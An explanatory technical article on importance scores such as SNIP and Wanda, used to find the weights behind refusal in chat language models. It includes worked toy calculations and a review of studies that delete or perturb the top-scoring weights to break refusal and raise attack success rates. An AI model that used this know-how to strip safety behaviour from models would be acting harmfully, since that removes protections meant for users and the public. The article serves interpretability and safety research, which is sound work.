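# Importance scores for finding the weights behind refusal in language models

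## What it means to score weights for refusal

What a large language model writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with committing fraud, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Since training works by changing weights, the difference between a model that refuses and one that does not must lie somewhere in the weights. To try to find where, researchers use an importance score, a formula that gives each weight a number. A high number is supposed to mean that refusal depends heavily on that weight.

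People want such a map for two reasons. The first is that if refusal rests on a small set of weights, that might explain why it breaks so easily. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited attempt to map these weights in Meta's Llama-2 chat models, suggests this explanation. The second is that developers might protect those weights while retraining a model for another task. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) names this as a central motivation for the whole line of work, then gives reasons to doubt that current methods can make it possible.

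### Layers, activations and gradients

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both parts rely on linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W:

y = Wx, so that y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + …

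Row i of W holds the weights that produce output i, and column j holds the weights that multiply input j. Some models also add a constant to each output, which makes no difference here. Each Llama-2 block contains seven linear layers, four in attention and three in the MLP. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that linear layers hold around 99% of a language model's parameters, so scoring only these layers covers nearly all of them.

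The numbers in x are activations, which differ from token to token, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs is enough to show how weights and activations interact, and later sections use it to compute their scores. Its "safety tokens" represent tokens in refusals of harmful prompts, and its "utility tokens" represent tokens in ordinary helpful answers.

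| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, row 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| W, row 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety token | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety token | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility token | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility token | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the safety token (1, 0, 2), the outputs are 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and 0.5 + 0 + 4 = 4.5. Researchers use the term ablation for switching off part of a model to see what changes. Ablating the last weight in row 2, by setting it to zero, lowers output 2 from 4.5 to 0.5. The same ablation changes nothing for the utility token (3, 0, 0), because the weight multiplies an activation of zero, but it lowers output 2 from 3 to 1 for (0, 1, 1). How much a weight matters therefore depends on the data.

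The toy example measures change in a layer's own output. Measuring change in the model's final output requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. Wei and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a response after a prompt. If the model gives a certain refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight moves a little. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. When the response is a refusal, a large gradient means that a small change to the weight makes that refusal noticeably more or less likely. Ablation is a larger change, so the gradient can only estimate its effect.

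### Refusal and the attack success rate

Wei and colleagues point out that to refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, a model must recognise that the user wants a list of steps and that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then compose a reply that declines. Much of this is ordinary language ability, so a score computed on refusals will tend to pick up weights that the model needs for reading and writing any text.

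A model can also get refusal wrong in two ways. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, uses the term under-refusal for answering a harmful prompt and over-refusal for declining a harmless one that sounds sensitive. The usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, so it covers only under-refusal. The "attack" may be just a plainly worded harmful request.

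Wei and colleagues count a reply as a success if it contains no typical refusal phrase. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, have another language model, GPT-4o, judge the replies. Differences of a few points in ASR may not survive a change of judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges on the same replies by a Llama-2 and a Llama-3 model to one kind of attack. The ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack, although the difference one of them found could well have been chance. Large effects are more robust to the choice of judge, since a method that strips out refusal directly raised the ASR by 58 to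 91 points under all eight.

Phrase matching has another weakness in experiments that damage a model. A model that produces gibberish produces no refusal phrases, so phrase matching counts the attack as a success. Wei and colleagues observe that removing the weights with the highest safety scores can impair a model's ability to write grammatical text. An ASR from an ablation experiment therefore means little without a measure of the model's general ability.

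Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities validly. Before-and-after figures from one study, with the same prompts and the same judge, have a fair chance of meeting that standard, but figures from different studies mostly don't. Chouldechova and colleagues also note growing criticism of equating safety with refusal. That criticism is less serious here, because the scores are meant to locate refusal, but it means that a "safety weight" in this literature is at best a refusal weight.

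### A ranking borrowed from pruning

Two of the four main scores, SNIP and Wanda, began as tools for pruning, the practice of shrinking a neural network by deleting weights it can do without. The other two, ActSVD and ESI, came later, from researchers who were already studying safety. The direct way to find dispensable weights is to delete each weight in turn and measure the loss, but Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, note that a network with m weights would then need m + 1 passes over the data. This is infeasible for a model with seven billion weights. A gradient can be used to estimate the effect of deleting each weight, with only one forward and one backward pass for all of them. Researchers have proposed such estimates since the late 1980s, and pruning remains in ordinary use. *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, a 2026 paper on compressing a Polish language model, combines pruning with training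 the smaller model to imitate the larger one.

Wei and colleagues computed the pruning scores SNIP and Wanda on refusals of harmful prompts. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring weights, but they identified the highest-scoring ones and asked whether refusal would disappear without them.

Pruning removes the lowest-scoring weights, so it needs the score to be right about the bottom of the ranking. Mistakes in the order of the top few percent don't affect the result, because all of those weights stay in the model. A search for refusal weights relies on the top of the ranking, which success at pruning does not test. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tests scores separately for general language ability and for refusal, and makes the related point that a score can be good at finding generally important parts of a model and still fail to find the parts that carry one particular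 behaviour.

### Weights, neurons and directions

An importance score can rate weights, neurons or directions. A weight is one entry of W. A neuron here means a whole row or column of W, and ablating a row sets one of the layer's outputs to zero. A direction is a fixed combination of outputs, such as "both outputs rise by the same amount" in the toy layer. Removing that direction turns row 1 from (2, 1, 0.5) into (0.75, 0, −0.75) and row 2 into (−0.75, 0, 0.75), so the two outputs always sum to zero. This changes all six weights, and deleting individual weights could not produce the same effect.

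The units also differ greatly in number. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, like those in the attention layers of the smallest Llama-2 model, has about 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 rows and at most 4,096 independent directions. A claim about three percent of the weights therefore doesn't imply one about three percent of the directions, or vice versa. Li and colleagues also examine two methods that use coarser units. One selects whole transformer layers, and the other scores the small add-on matrices (LoRA weights) that developers train on top of a fixed model.

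The vocabulary is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons" and directions "ranks". Eswar and colleagues use "neuron" for a row and warn their readers about it. *ConceptPrune* (2024), on image generators, calls matrix entries "weight neurons" to distinguish them from neurons at a layer's output. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a neuron is an activation inside the MLP together with the column of weights through which it acts on the rest of the model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues for its definition but uses the word differently, for a single channel whose activation it reads. A reader who sees that some percentage of "neurons" controls refusal should check what the authors counted.

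### The procedure in five steps

Most of the studies follow the same outline, whichever unit they choose.

1. Choose calibration data, the prompts and responses on which to compute the score. Wei and colleagues started from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and set 100 aside for testing. They gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-chat and collected its refusals, in one version whole and in another cut down to the opening verdict ("I am sorry"). Each computation used a sample of 128 prompt-response pairs. A matching sample of harmless instructions and answers served to find the weights that matter for ordinary work.

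2. Compute a score for every unit. The main options multiply a weight by its gradient (SNIP), multiply a weight's size by the size of the activations it meets (Wanda), break a layer's outputs into directions (ActSVD), or combine the gradient of a judged safety value with an estimate of how far the weight varies (ESI).

3. Rank the units within a comparison group, which is the term Sun and colleagues use for the set of weights that compete with one another. The group can be a row, a layer or the entire network. They found that rows work best for pruning language models, and Wei and colleagues took over that choice. It has a side effect: if the top 1% of every row goes into the set, then every row of every layer contributes equally, and the raw set cannot reveal that some layers matter more for refusal than others.

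4. Cut the ranking at a threshold, such as the top 1%. Nothing in the scores dictates the threshold. Qi and colleagues report results at five of them, from 0.1% to 5%. The size of a chosen set is thus partly the researcher's decision, and it becomes a finding only when smaller sets fail to do the same job.

5. Change the chosen units and measure what happens to refusal. Wei and colleagues set weights to zero; Qi and colleagues add random noise to them, and test on two prompt collections that played no part in the scoring. The effect need not be a loss of refusal. Eswar and colleagues zero rows that push a model towards complying and look for refusals to increase.

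The final test needs a control, because any kind of damage to the weights can disturb refusal. When Wei and colleagues zeroed a random 10% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to below 0.5 and its refusals weakened noticeably. Milder damage has much less effect. When Qi and colleagues added noise to a random 5% of the weights in an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, its ASR on one test set rose only from 15.3% to 16.5%. The effect of a random change depends on its size and kind, so each study has to run its own control.

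Zeroing weights can push a network into internal states it never met in training, and the change in behaviour may come from those unfamiliar states rather than from the loss of what the weights did. To test for this, Eswar and colleagues zero the same number of rows in each layer as the score selected, but choose the rows at random. If only the selected rows change refusal, then neither the general disruption from zeroing weights nor the choice of layers can explain the result. They also check that the edited model still answers harmless prompts and writes fluent text. Qi and colleagues use a weaker control, comparing against weights drawn at random from the whole model, which leaves open the possibility that the score found little more than the right layers.

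### What a good result should show

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for calling a set of weights a safety region. *Reliability* means that changing the set changes how the model responds to safety-related prompts. *Locality* means that the change does not affect the model's other abilities. *Convergent identifiability* means that different calibration datasets lead to the same set, even when one is about drugs and another about cybercrime. They write that earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent but had not verified convergent identifiability.

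Convergent identifiability is useful only in combination with reliability. A score that ignored the calibration data and ranked weights by size would pick the same set every time, without using any information about refusal.

One can also object that it asks too much, because a model may have several separate sets of weights that are each enough to change refusal. A score could then pick one set with one dataset and another set with a different dataset, and be right both times. Eswar and colleagues take a similar position. They require that changing the selected rows has the intended effect and that changing random rows in the same layers does not, but they do not claim that the selected rows are necessary or unique. That is enough for someone who wants an edit that works, but not for someone who wants to protect refusal by freezing the weights behind it, because the other sets could still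 be changed.

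## Gradient times weight: the SNIP score

Lee and colleagues designed SNIP (single-shot network pruning) to delete weights once, before any training, and then train only those that remained. Pruning had usually meant training a network, deleting some weights, retraining to repair the damage and repeating. Before training, a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance because the weights are random, so SNIP uses each weight's effect on the loss instead.

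To measure that effect, Lee and colleagues gave every weight w a switch c, so that the network uses c·w in place of w. Setting c to 1 leaves the network unchanged, and setting it to 0 deletes the weight. They used the rate at which the loss changes with c at c = 1, instead of trying both settings for every weight. Its size is roughly 100 times the change in loss from shrinking the weight by 1%. By the chain rule, the rate equals w·∂L/∂w, a form given in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), which adapts the score to image-recognition networks. Lee and colleagues took the absolute value, ranked all the weights in the network together and kept the highest-scoring ones. In one small classifier of handwritten digits, they deleted 95% of the 267,000 weights before training, and the error rate after training was 1.6%, against 1.7% for the full network.

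A side experiment in the same paper is more relevant to refusal. Lee and colleagues computed the scores on images of a single digit and looked at which first-layer weights survived pruning. With a batch of 0s, the surviving weights were mostly those connected to pixels where people draw a 0. With a single image of an 8, they formed the shape of an 8. The ranking therefore visibly depended on the calibration data. A search for refusal weights relies on the same dependence, but its result can't be checked against a picture.

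### The formula for refusals

Wei and colleagues applied the score to a chat model that had finished training, with the loss L set to the negative log-probability of a refusal given a harmful prompt. The reasoning is a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the slope of the loss at the current weight in a straight line all the way to zero:

L(with w set to 0) ≈ L + (0 − w)·∂L/∂w

The predicted change in the loss is therefore −w·∂L/∂w. Wei and colleagues take its absolute value for each prompt-refusal pair and average over the pairs:

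score of W_ij = average of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

Under the linear approximation, a high score means that deleting the weight would change the probability of these refusals a lot, either up or down.

The gradient in this formula has a simple structure. In a linear layer, W_ij affects the loss only by carrying input j into output i, and it does so at every token. If g_i is the output gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as output i rises, then

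∂L/∂W_ij = sum over tokens of g_i · x_j

To score highly, a weight needs to be fairly large and to multiply sizeable activations at tokens where its output affects the loss. The sum includes the prompt's tokens. The loss counts only the refusal's tokens, but attention carries information forward from the prompt, so changing an output at a prompt token can change the refusal. A weight that helps detect a harmful request can therefore score highly even if it contributes only at prompt tokens.

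Researchers still use the formula, with variations. Li and colleagues rank weights within each matrix rather than within each row. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to the differences between a model's weights before and after extra training on harmful data. Here W_ij is the change in a weight, and the score estimates the effect of undoing only that change.

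### Where to take the absolute value

The toy layer shows how the calculation works. Suppose the backward pass gives output gradients of (1, 1) at the first safety token, (1, 0, 2), and (−1, 1) at the second, (0, 1, 2). Raising output 1 then increases the loss at the first token and reduces it at the second. For row 1, whose weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, the numbers are:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
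|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × gradient, first token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × gradient, second token | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Score if the tokens form one example | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score if they are two examples | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the two tokens belong to one refusal, SNIP adds their contributions before taking the absolute value. The third weight contributes 1 and −1, which cancel, so its score is 0. If the tokens are two separate refusals, SNIP takes the absolute values first, so nothing cancels. Averaging then halves the scores of the first two weights without changing their order, but the third weight moves from last place to joint first. In row 2 the order stays the same because both output gradients are positive there. The scores are (0.5, 1, 8) with one example and (0.25, 0.5, 4) with two.

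Lee and colleagues average the loss over a whole batch and then take the absolute value, which would give row 1 scores of (1, 0.5, 0) for the two refusals. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example separately, following earlier work on pruning attention heads. Both methods are called SNIP, but they can select different weights from the same model and data.

Even in Wei and colleagues' version, the gradients from different tokens in one refusal can cancel. Their prompt-response pairs averaged about 176 tokens with whole refusals and 49 with only the opening verdict, so the longer set leaves more room for cancellation. This may not matter much in practice, since they found similar trade-offs between lost refusals and lost ability with both sets.

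### How far off the estimate can be

Lee and colleagues describe the SNIP score as an infinitesimal version of the actual effect of deleting a weight. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier findings that such first-order estimates can be inaccurate in some layers, especially deeper ones, where deleting low-scoring units still raises the loss noticeably.

A hypothetical model that only decides whether to refuse shows how large the error can get. It refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is a single weight times an activation of 1. The table compares the model with a weight of 4 and with a weight of 1.

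| Weight | Probability of refusal | SNIP score | Actual rise in loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.072 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.380 |

Deleting the larger weight does nearly twice as much damage, yet its score is only about a quarter as high. When the model is already almost certain to refuse, the loss is nearly flat, and the score's straight-line estimate misses the steep part of the curve further down. In a real model with billions of weights, deleting one rarely moves the loss this far, but deleting a few percent at once can.

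That raises the problem of interactions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use a signed relative of SNIP to find weights behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false beliefs, and they set out what the first-order estimate leaves out. If s_a is the predicted change from deleting weight a alone, the change from deleting a whole set is approximately

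sum of s_a + ½ · sum over all pairs (a, b) of w_a · w_b · H_ab

where H_ab, an entry of what mathematicians call the Hessian, measures how the gradient for weight a changes as weight b moves. SNIP keeps the first sum and drops the second. Two weights with low scores can therefore have a large effect together, and two with high scores can be partly redundant. In the one-decision model, adding a second weight of 4 makes s equal to 8. Deleting either weight then raises the loss by only 0.018, because the other one is enough to keep the model refusing. Deleting both raises it by 0.693, about nineteen times the sum of the separate effects.

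Shapira and colleagues delete only 1,000 weights out of billions, but they warn that a small number of deletions does not by itself make these interaction terms small. Calculating the missing terms isn't an option, since a model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10^19 entries.

The score is still useful despite both problems, because researchers can delete the selected weights and measure the effect. But a low score is weak evidence that a weight has nothing to do with refusal. If either of two sets of weights can produce refusal without the other, SNIP can give both sets low scores, and researchers would not select them for testing.

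Qi and colleagues make a different criticism, that multiplying by the weight assumes each weight changes in proportion to its size. This assumption is exactly right for deletion, since setting w to zero changes it by −w. It is much less suitable for predicting which weights retraining will disturb, because retraining need not change large weights more than small ones. Qi and colleagues also object to measuring safety by the probability of a fixed text.

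The score multiplies the gradient by the weight, so high-scoring weights tend to be large. A random draw from all the weights is therefore too easy a control, because it compares deleting large weights with deleting mostly small ones. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, sort the selected weights in each matrix into 20 bins by size and draw the same number of other weights from each bin. They were looking for weights that help a model write harmful answers. Deleting the matched random weights, or the next weights in the ranking, did not reproduce the effect of deleting the selected ones. So the gradient adds information beyond size, at least for harmful answers.

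### Weights that work against refusal

Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. In the toy layer, the first weight in row 1 has the top score whether the tokens form one refusal or two. But its product with the gradient is positive, so deleting it should lower the loss and make the refusals more likely. If we keep the direction and use positive scores for weights whose deletion makes refusals less likely, the average scores for row 1 are (−1, 0.5, 0). Only the second weight supports refusal, but it ranks last in Wei and colleagues' version.

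Lee and colleagues ignored the sign because they wanted to keep any weight that training could use, and in an untrained network that includes weights with a large effect in either direction. This reason doesn't apply when searching a trained model for the weights that make it refuse. Orgad and colleagues point out the difference and use both versions. They keep the sign when choosing weights to delete, because they want weights that support a behaviour. They drop it when choosing weights to protect for ordinary tasks, because a large effect in either direction is a reason to leave a weight alone.

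When Orgad and colleagues computed the signed score on refusals, deleting the selected weights did not properly remove the behaviour. They had more success when they collected harmful answers from a version of the model with its refusals disabled, then deleted the weights that most strongly suppressed those answers. Wei and colleagues' approach deletes roughly 2,600 times as many weights for a comparable loss of refusal. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, the two sets of weights overlapped by 0.02%.

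### When the model writes its own calibration data

Orgad and colleagues report the failure on refusals without establishing a cause. The formula suggests one, but this is an inference from the mathematics that no experiment has confirmed. Like Wei and colleagues, they computed scores on refusals that the model itself had written. A model usually gives high probability to its own text, so the loss is low and the gradients tend to be small, as with the weight of 4 in the one-decision model. More surprising refusals therefore add much more to the average than refusals the model would almost certainly give.

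With the sign kept, the gradients of the loss can be averaged over the refusals a model writes for one prompt. If each refusal is weighted by how often the model writes it, the average equals the gradient of −log P, where P is the probability that the model refuses in any wording, which is what the search is about. Effects that only make one wording more likely than another cancel out. However, this gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − P, all else being equal, so it is close to zero for a model that refuses 99.9% of the time. With a limited sample of refusals, the noise from wording could easily be larger than the signal. Harmful answers don't have this problem, because a model that normally refuses gives them low probability, and their gradients can be large.

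Wei and colleagues take absolute values first, which prevents the cancellation and leaves plenty of scores to rank. With absolute values, though, a weight can score highly because it affects whether a refusal begins with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Deleting the top-scoring weights does break refusal, so the score must pick up more than wording, but the formula doesn't separate the choice to refuse from the choice of words.

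Formatting can cause similar trouble. Chat models receive their input with markup that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Orgad and colleagues found the scores substantially more effective when they left this markup out of the calibration data, even though the models perform best with it in normal use. They suspect that including the markup makes the score pick out weights that process it. Their evidence comes from harmful and ordinary answers, but there's no obvious reason refusals would be different.

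### The cost of a backward pass

Gradients also take up memory. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that later refinements of these scores still need a lot of computation and memory for gradients. At two bytes per number, a model with seven billion weights occupies about 14 GB. The gradients need another 14 GB, as does a running total of the scores, and the backward pass also has to store activations.

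Whether absolute values are taken before averaging also affects how much computation the score takes. With signs kept, the average score is just the weight times the gradient of the average loss, as Orgad and colleagues note, so a computer can process many examples together. Taking absolute values first requires a separate gradient for every example, or 128 gradients for Wei and colleagues' sample. This was manageable for the models they studied. On a single graphics card with 80 GB of memory, a typical weight-level experiment took 0.2 hours for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 0.5 hours for the thirteen-billion one. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 140 GB for its gradients alone, so it would not fit on such a card. Wanda avoids the backward pass by leaving out the output gradient and using only the weight and its input activations.

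## Activation-weighted magnitude: the Wanda score

Wanda is short for "weights and activations". Sun and colleagues designed it to prune large language models after magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, had failed on them. When they deleted half the weights of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 5.68 to 17.29. Deleting only 20% of the weights of OPT, a 13-billion-parameter model, raised its perplexity from about 10 to about 9,000.

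Sun and colleagues blame outlier activations. In models above roughly six billion parameters, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these can affect the output more than a large weight that multiplies an ordinary activation, but magnitude pruning deletes the small weight anyway. Wanda therefore multiplies the size of the weight by the size of its input:

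score of W_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here X_j is the list of values that input j takes across the calibration tokens, and ‖X_j‖ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Removing half of the LLaMA model's weights using this score raised its perplexity to only 7.26.

In the toy layer, the safety tokens are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), so the input norms are 1, 1 and √8, or about 2.83. On the utility tokens they are 3, 1 and 1. Multiplying by the weights gives these scores:

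| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, safety tokens | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Row 2, safety tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 5.66 |
| Row 1, utility tokens | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Row 2, utility tokens | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The calibration data affects the scores only through the input activation norms, one per column of the weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 norms. Two weights in the same column share a norm, so the one with the larger magnitude always scores higher, whatever the calibration text.

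This makes the score easy to estimate. A half-pruned Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.53 with one calibration sequence and 6.45 with 128. Li and colleagues found that Wanda's selections overlap more across datasets than SNIP's do, probably in part because the size of each weight stays the same when the data changes.

### The problem behind the score

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, treat pruning as a separate problem for each layer: delete weights while keeping the layer's output as close as possible to the original. Wanda addresses a version in which the surviving weights keep their values. Let X be the table of all the inputs, and let M be a mask, a grid of 0s and 1s with a 0 for each deleted weight. The aim is to choose the M with the required number of 0s that minimises

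‖WX − (M ⊙ W)X‖²

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The whole expression is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's outputs.

For a single deletion, Wanda gives this error exactly. Deleting W_ij changes output i by W_ij·x_j at each token, so the squared error is W_ij²·‖X_j‖², which is the Wanda score squared. For example, deleting the last weight in row 2 lowers output 2 by 4 at both safety tokens. The squared error is 16 + 16 = 32, and the Wanda score is its square root, about 5.66. Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* that deleting one weight leaves the other scores unchanged. Computing all the scores once therefore gives the same result as repeatedly deleting the lowest-scoring weight. *QK-Wanda* (2026) adds the condition that the layer's inputs stay fixed.

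When several weights are deleted, the total error can differ from the sum of their squared scores. If weights 1 and 3 in row 1 are both deleted, output 1 falls by 3 at the first safety token and by 1 at the second, so the error is 3² + 1² = 10. Their squared scores add up to 6, and the other 4 arises because inputs 1 and 3 are both active at the first token. In *SparseSwaps*, Zimmer, Roux and colleagues (2025) show that Wanda minimises an upper bound on the error that ignores such interactions.

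Finding the best mask is NP-hard even for one row, so no known method can solve large cases efficiently. Zimmer and colleagues instead improve Wanda's mask by swapping one kept weight for one deleted weight at a time, which reduced the error in some layers by up to 60%.

Lower error in each layer does not guarantee a better model, however. Roux and colleagues found that their own optimiser often reduced the layer error substantially but left the model with worse perplexity than Wanda did. Preventing the optimiser from deleting some of the weights with the highest Wanda scores consistently improved the results, which they take as a sign that Wanda reliably identifies weights worth keeping. This is evidence about the highest-scoring weights, which ordinary pruning results do not test, but it concerns general language ability, not refusal.

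### How SparseGPT's score reduces to Wanda's

SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights in a row to compensate for each deletion. Its score is the error that remains after the best possible adjustment:

W_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj, where H = XXᵀ

Each diagonal entry H_jj is ‖X_j‖², and each off-diagonal entry H_jk adds up x_j·x_k over the tokens, so it measures how strongly two inputs vary together. If the off-diagonal entries are treated as zero, inverting H just means inverting each diagonal entry. Then [H⁻¹]_jj is 1/‖X_j‖², and the score becomes

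W_ij² · ‖X_j‖² = (|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖)²

The square root is the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues give this derivation, which also drops a small constant that SparseGPT adds to the diagonal. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the three pruning methods as increasingly accurate approximations. Magnitude pruning ignores H, Wanda uses its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses all of it.

The off-diagonal entries can matter a great deal. For the toy safety tokens, H is

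| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Deleting the last weight in row 2 causes an error of 32 if nothing else changes. But changing the other two weights in the row from 0.5 and 1 to 4.5 and 5 restores both outputs exactly, so the error drops to zero. SparseGPT's version suits compression, where the aim is a smaller model that works. Ablation sets weights to zero without adjusting the others, so Wanda's version matches it more closely. Wanda is also much faster. Sun and colleagues computed the scores for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 0.54 seconds with Wanda and 203 seconds with SparseGPT, not counting the forward pass that both need.

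### Counting only the response

To look for refusal weights, Wei and colleagues computed the norms on response tokens only, because they wanted weights that contribute to the response. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* to look for weights behind harmful answers, reasoning that unsafe behaviour arises only while the model is generating text.

Counting the prompt's tokens could change the ranking. Suppose the token (3, 0, 0) belonged to the prompt of a toy refusal. Counting it would raise the norm of input 1 from 1 to 3.16 and the score of the first weight in row 2 from 0.5 to 1.58, moving that weight ahead of the second. In Wei and colleagues' shorter calibration set, which keeps only the opening verdict, the prompt probably makes up most of each example, so counting it would make the score mainly reflect what harmful requests look like.

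Leaving out the prompt has drawbacks too. The score doesn't count a weight's contribution to recognising a harmful request as the model reads it. It also leaves out the position where the model chooses the first word of its reply. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so the choice between "I" and "Sure" happens at the last token of the prompt. Both drawbacks follow from how the models work, and no experiment here measures how much they matter.

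Wei and colleagues also followed Sun and colleagues in working through the model one block at a time. After deleting weights from a block, they recompute its outputs and use them as the inputs for scoring the next block. Pruning removes weights that are supposed to be unimportant, so these inputs should change little. Deleting the highest-scoring weights could change them a lot, and the scores for later blocks would then be computed on an already damaged model.

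### Which weights compete with each other

Sun and colleagues preferred ranking weights within rows because it gave better pruning results. At 50% pruning, it gave the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model a perplexity of 7.26, compared with 7.95 for ranking across the whole layer. With magnitude pruning, ranking within rows also lowered perplexity, from 17.29 to 13.41. On two image classifiers, though, ranking across the layer worked slightly better, so the advantage of ranking within rows may be specific to language models.

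Ranking by row also simplifies the mathematics. Each row produces its own output, so deleting weights in one row does not change the error in another row's output. Zimmer and colleagues note that deleting the same share of every row splits the choice of which weights to delete into a separate problem for each row.

Ranking within each matrix, as Li and colleagues do, can select very different weights from ranking within each row. If every weight in row 2 of the toy layer were ten times larger, that row's safety scores would be (5, 10, 56.6). The order within the row would stay the same, but the three highest scores in the matrix would all be in row 2.

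In a Llama model, multiplying a row of the MLP's up-projection matrix by ten and dividing the matching column of the down-projection matrix by ten leaves the model's function unchanged. Wanda scores in the enlarged row rise tenfold, but SNIP scores stay the same because the gradients there become ten times smaller. Comparing Wanda scores between rows can therefore rank some weights higher because of a difference in scale that has no effect on the model's output. This is a mathematical argument for ranking within rows, separate from Sun and colleagues' experimental one.

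Comparisons across the whole model have a similar problem. Si and colleagues say that raw scores are not directly comparable between layers and components, so they standardise the scores within each component by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. SNIP scores need this less because they all estimate a change in the same quantity, the model's loss.

### When Wanda and SNIP agree

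Comparing the two formulas shows when they should give the same ranking. What follows is a derivation from the formulas, not an experimental result. With a single token, the gradient for W_ij is g_i·x_j, where g_i is the output gradient, so

SNIP score = |W_ij| · |g_i| · |x_j| = |g_i| · Wanda score

The factor |g_i| is the same for every weight in row i. Unless it is zero, both scores rank the row identically. With several tokens in one example, the scores become

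SNIP: |W_ij| · |sum over tokens of g_i · x_j|

Wanda: |W_ij| · √(sum over tokens of x_j²)

Wanda and SNIP can rank the weights in a row differently because contributions from tokens in the same example can cancel in SNIP. In the toy layer, this happens to W_13, the third weight in row 1, when both safety tokens belong to one refusal. The row's scores are (2, 1, 0) under SNIP and (2, 1, 1.41) under Wanda, so W_13 ranks last by SNIP but second by Wanda. Splitting the tokens into two refusals changes the SNIP scores but not the Wanda scores, because Wanda's formula doesn't depend on how tokens are grouped into examples.

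The scores can also differ because some examples have larger gradients than others. Suppose the two tokens are separate refusals, and the model assigns such high probability to the first that its output gradient for row 1 is 0.1 instead of 1. SNIP's scores change from (1, 0.5, 1) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.55), and the first weight drops from joint first to last. Wanda still ranks it first because it counts a large input in full, even where the model would almost certainly refuse anyway.

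The two rankings can also differ because SNIP includes prompt tokens in its gradient, while the version of Wanda used for refusal leaves them out. When weights from different rows are ranked together, the factor |g_i| also matters, so the rankings can differ even with a single token.

Suppose that within a single example, the output gradients vary randomly around zero from token to token, with a typical size of σ_i and no connection to the inputs. The square of the sum in the SNIP formula is then σ_i²·‖X_j‖² on average. The typical SNIP score is therefore σ_i times the Wanda score if both are computed over the same tokens, and σ_i is constant along the row. So if SNIP adds anything more than noise within a row, it comes from a connection between the gradients and the inputs, where some inputs tend to be active when the output matters for the refusal and always push the loss in the same direction.

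### What Wanda cannot see

Wanda measures how much a weight changes the output of its own layer, but not whether that output affects anything later in the model. If an output had no effect on later layers during refusals, its gradient would be zero, and so would the SNIP scores of the weights that produce it. Those weights could still have high Wanda scores, and ranking by row would select as many weights from their row as from any other.

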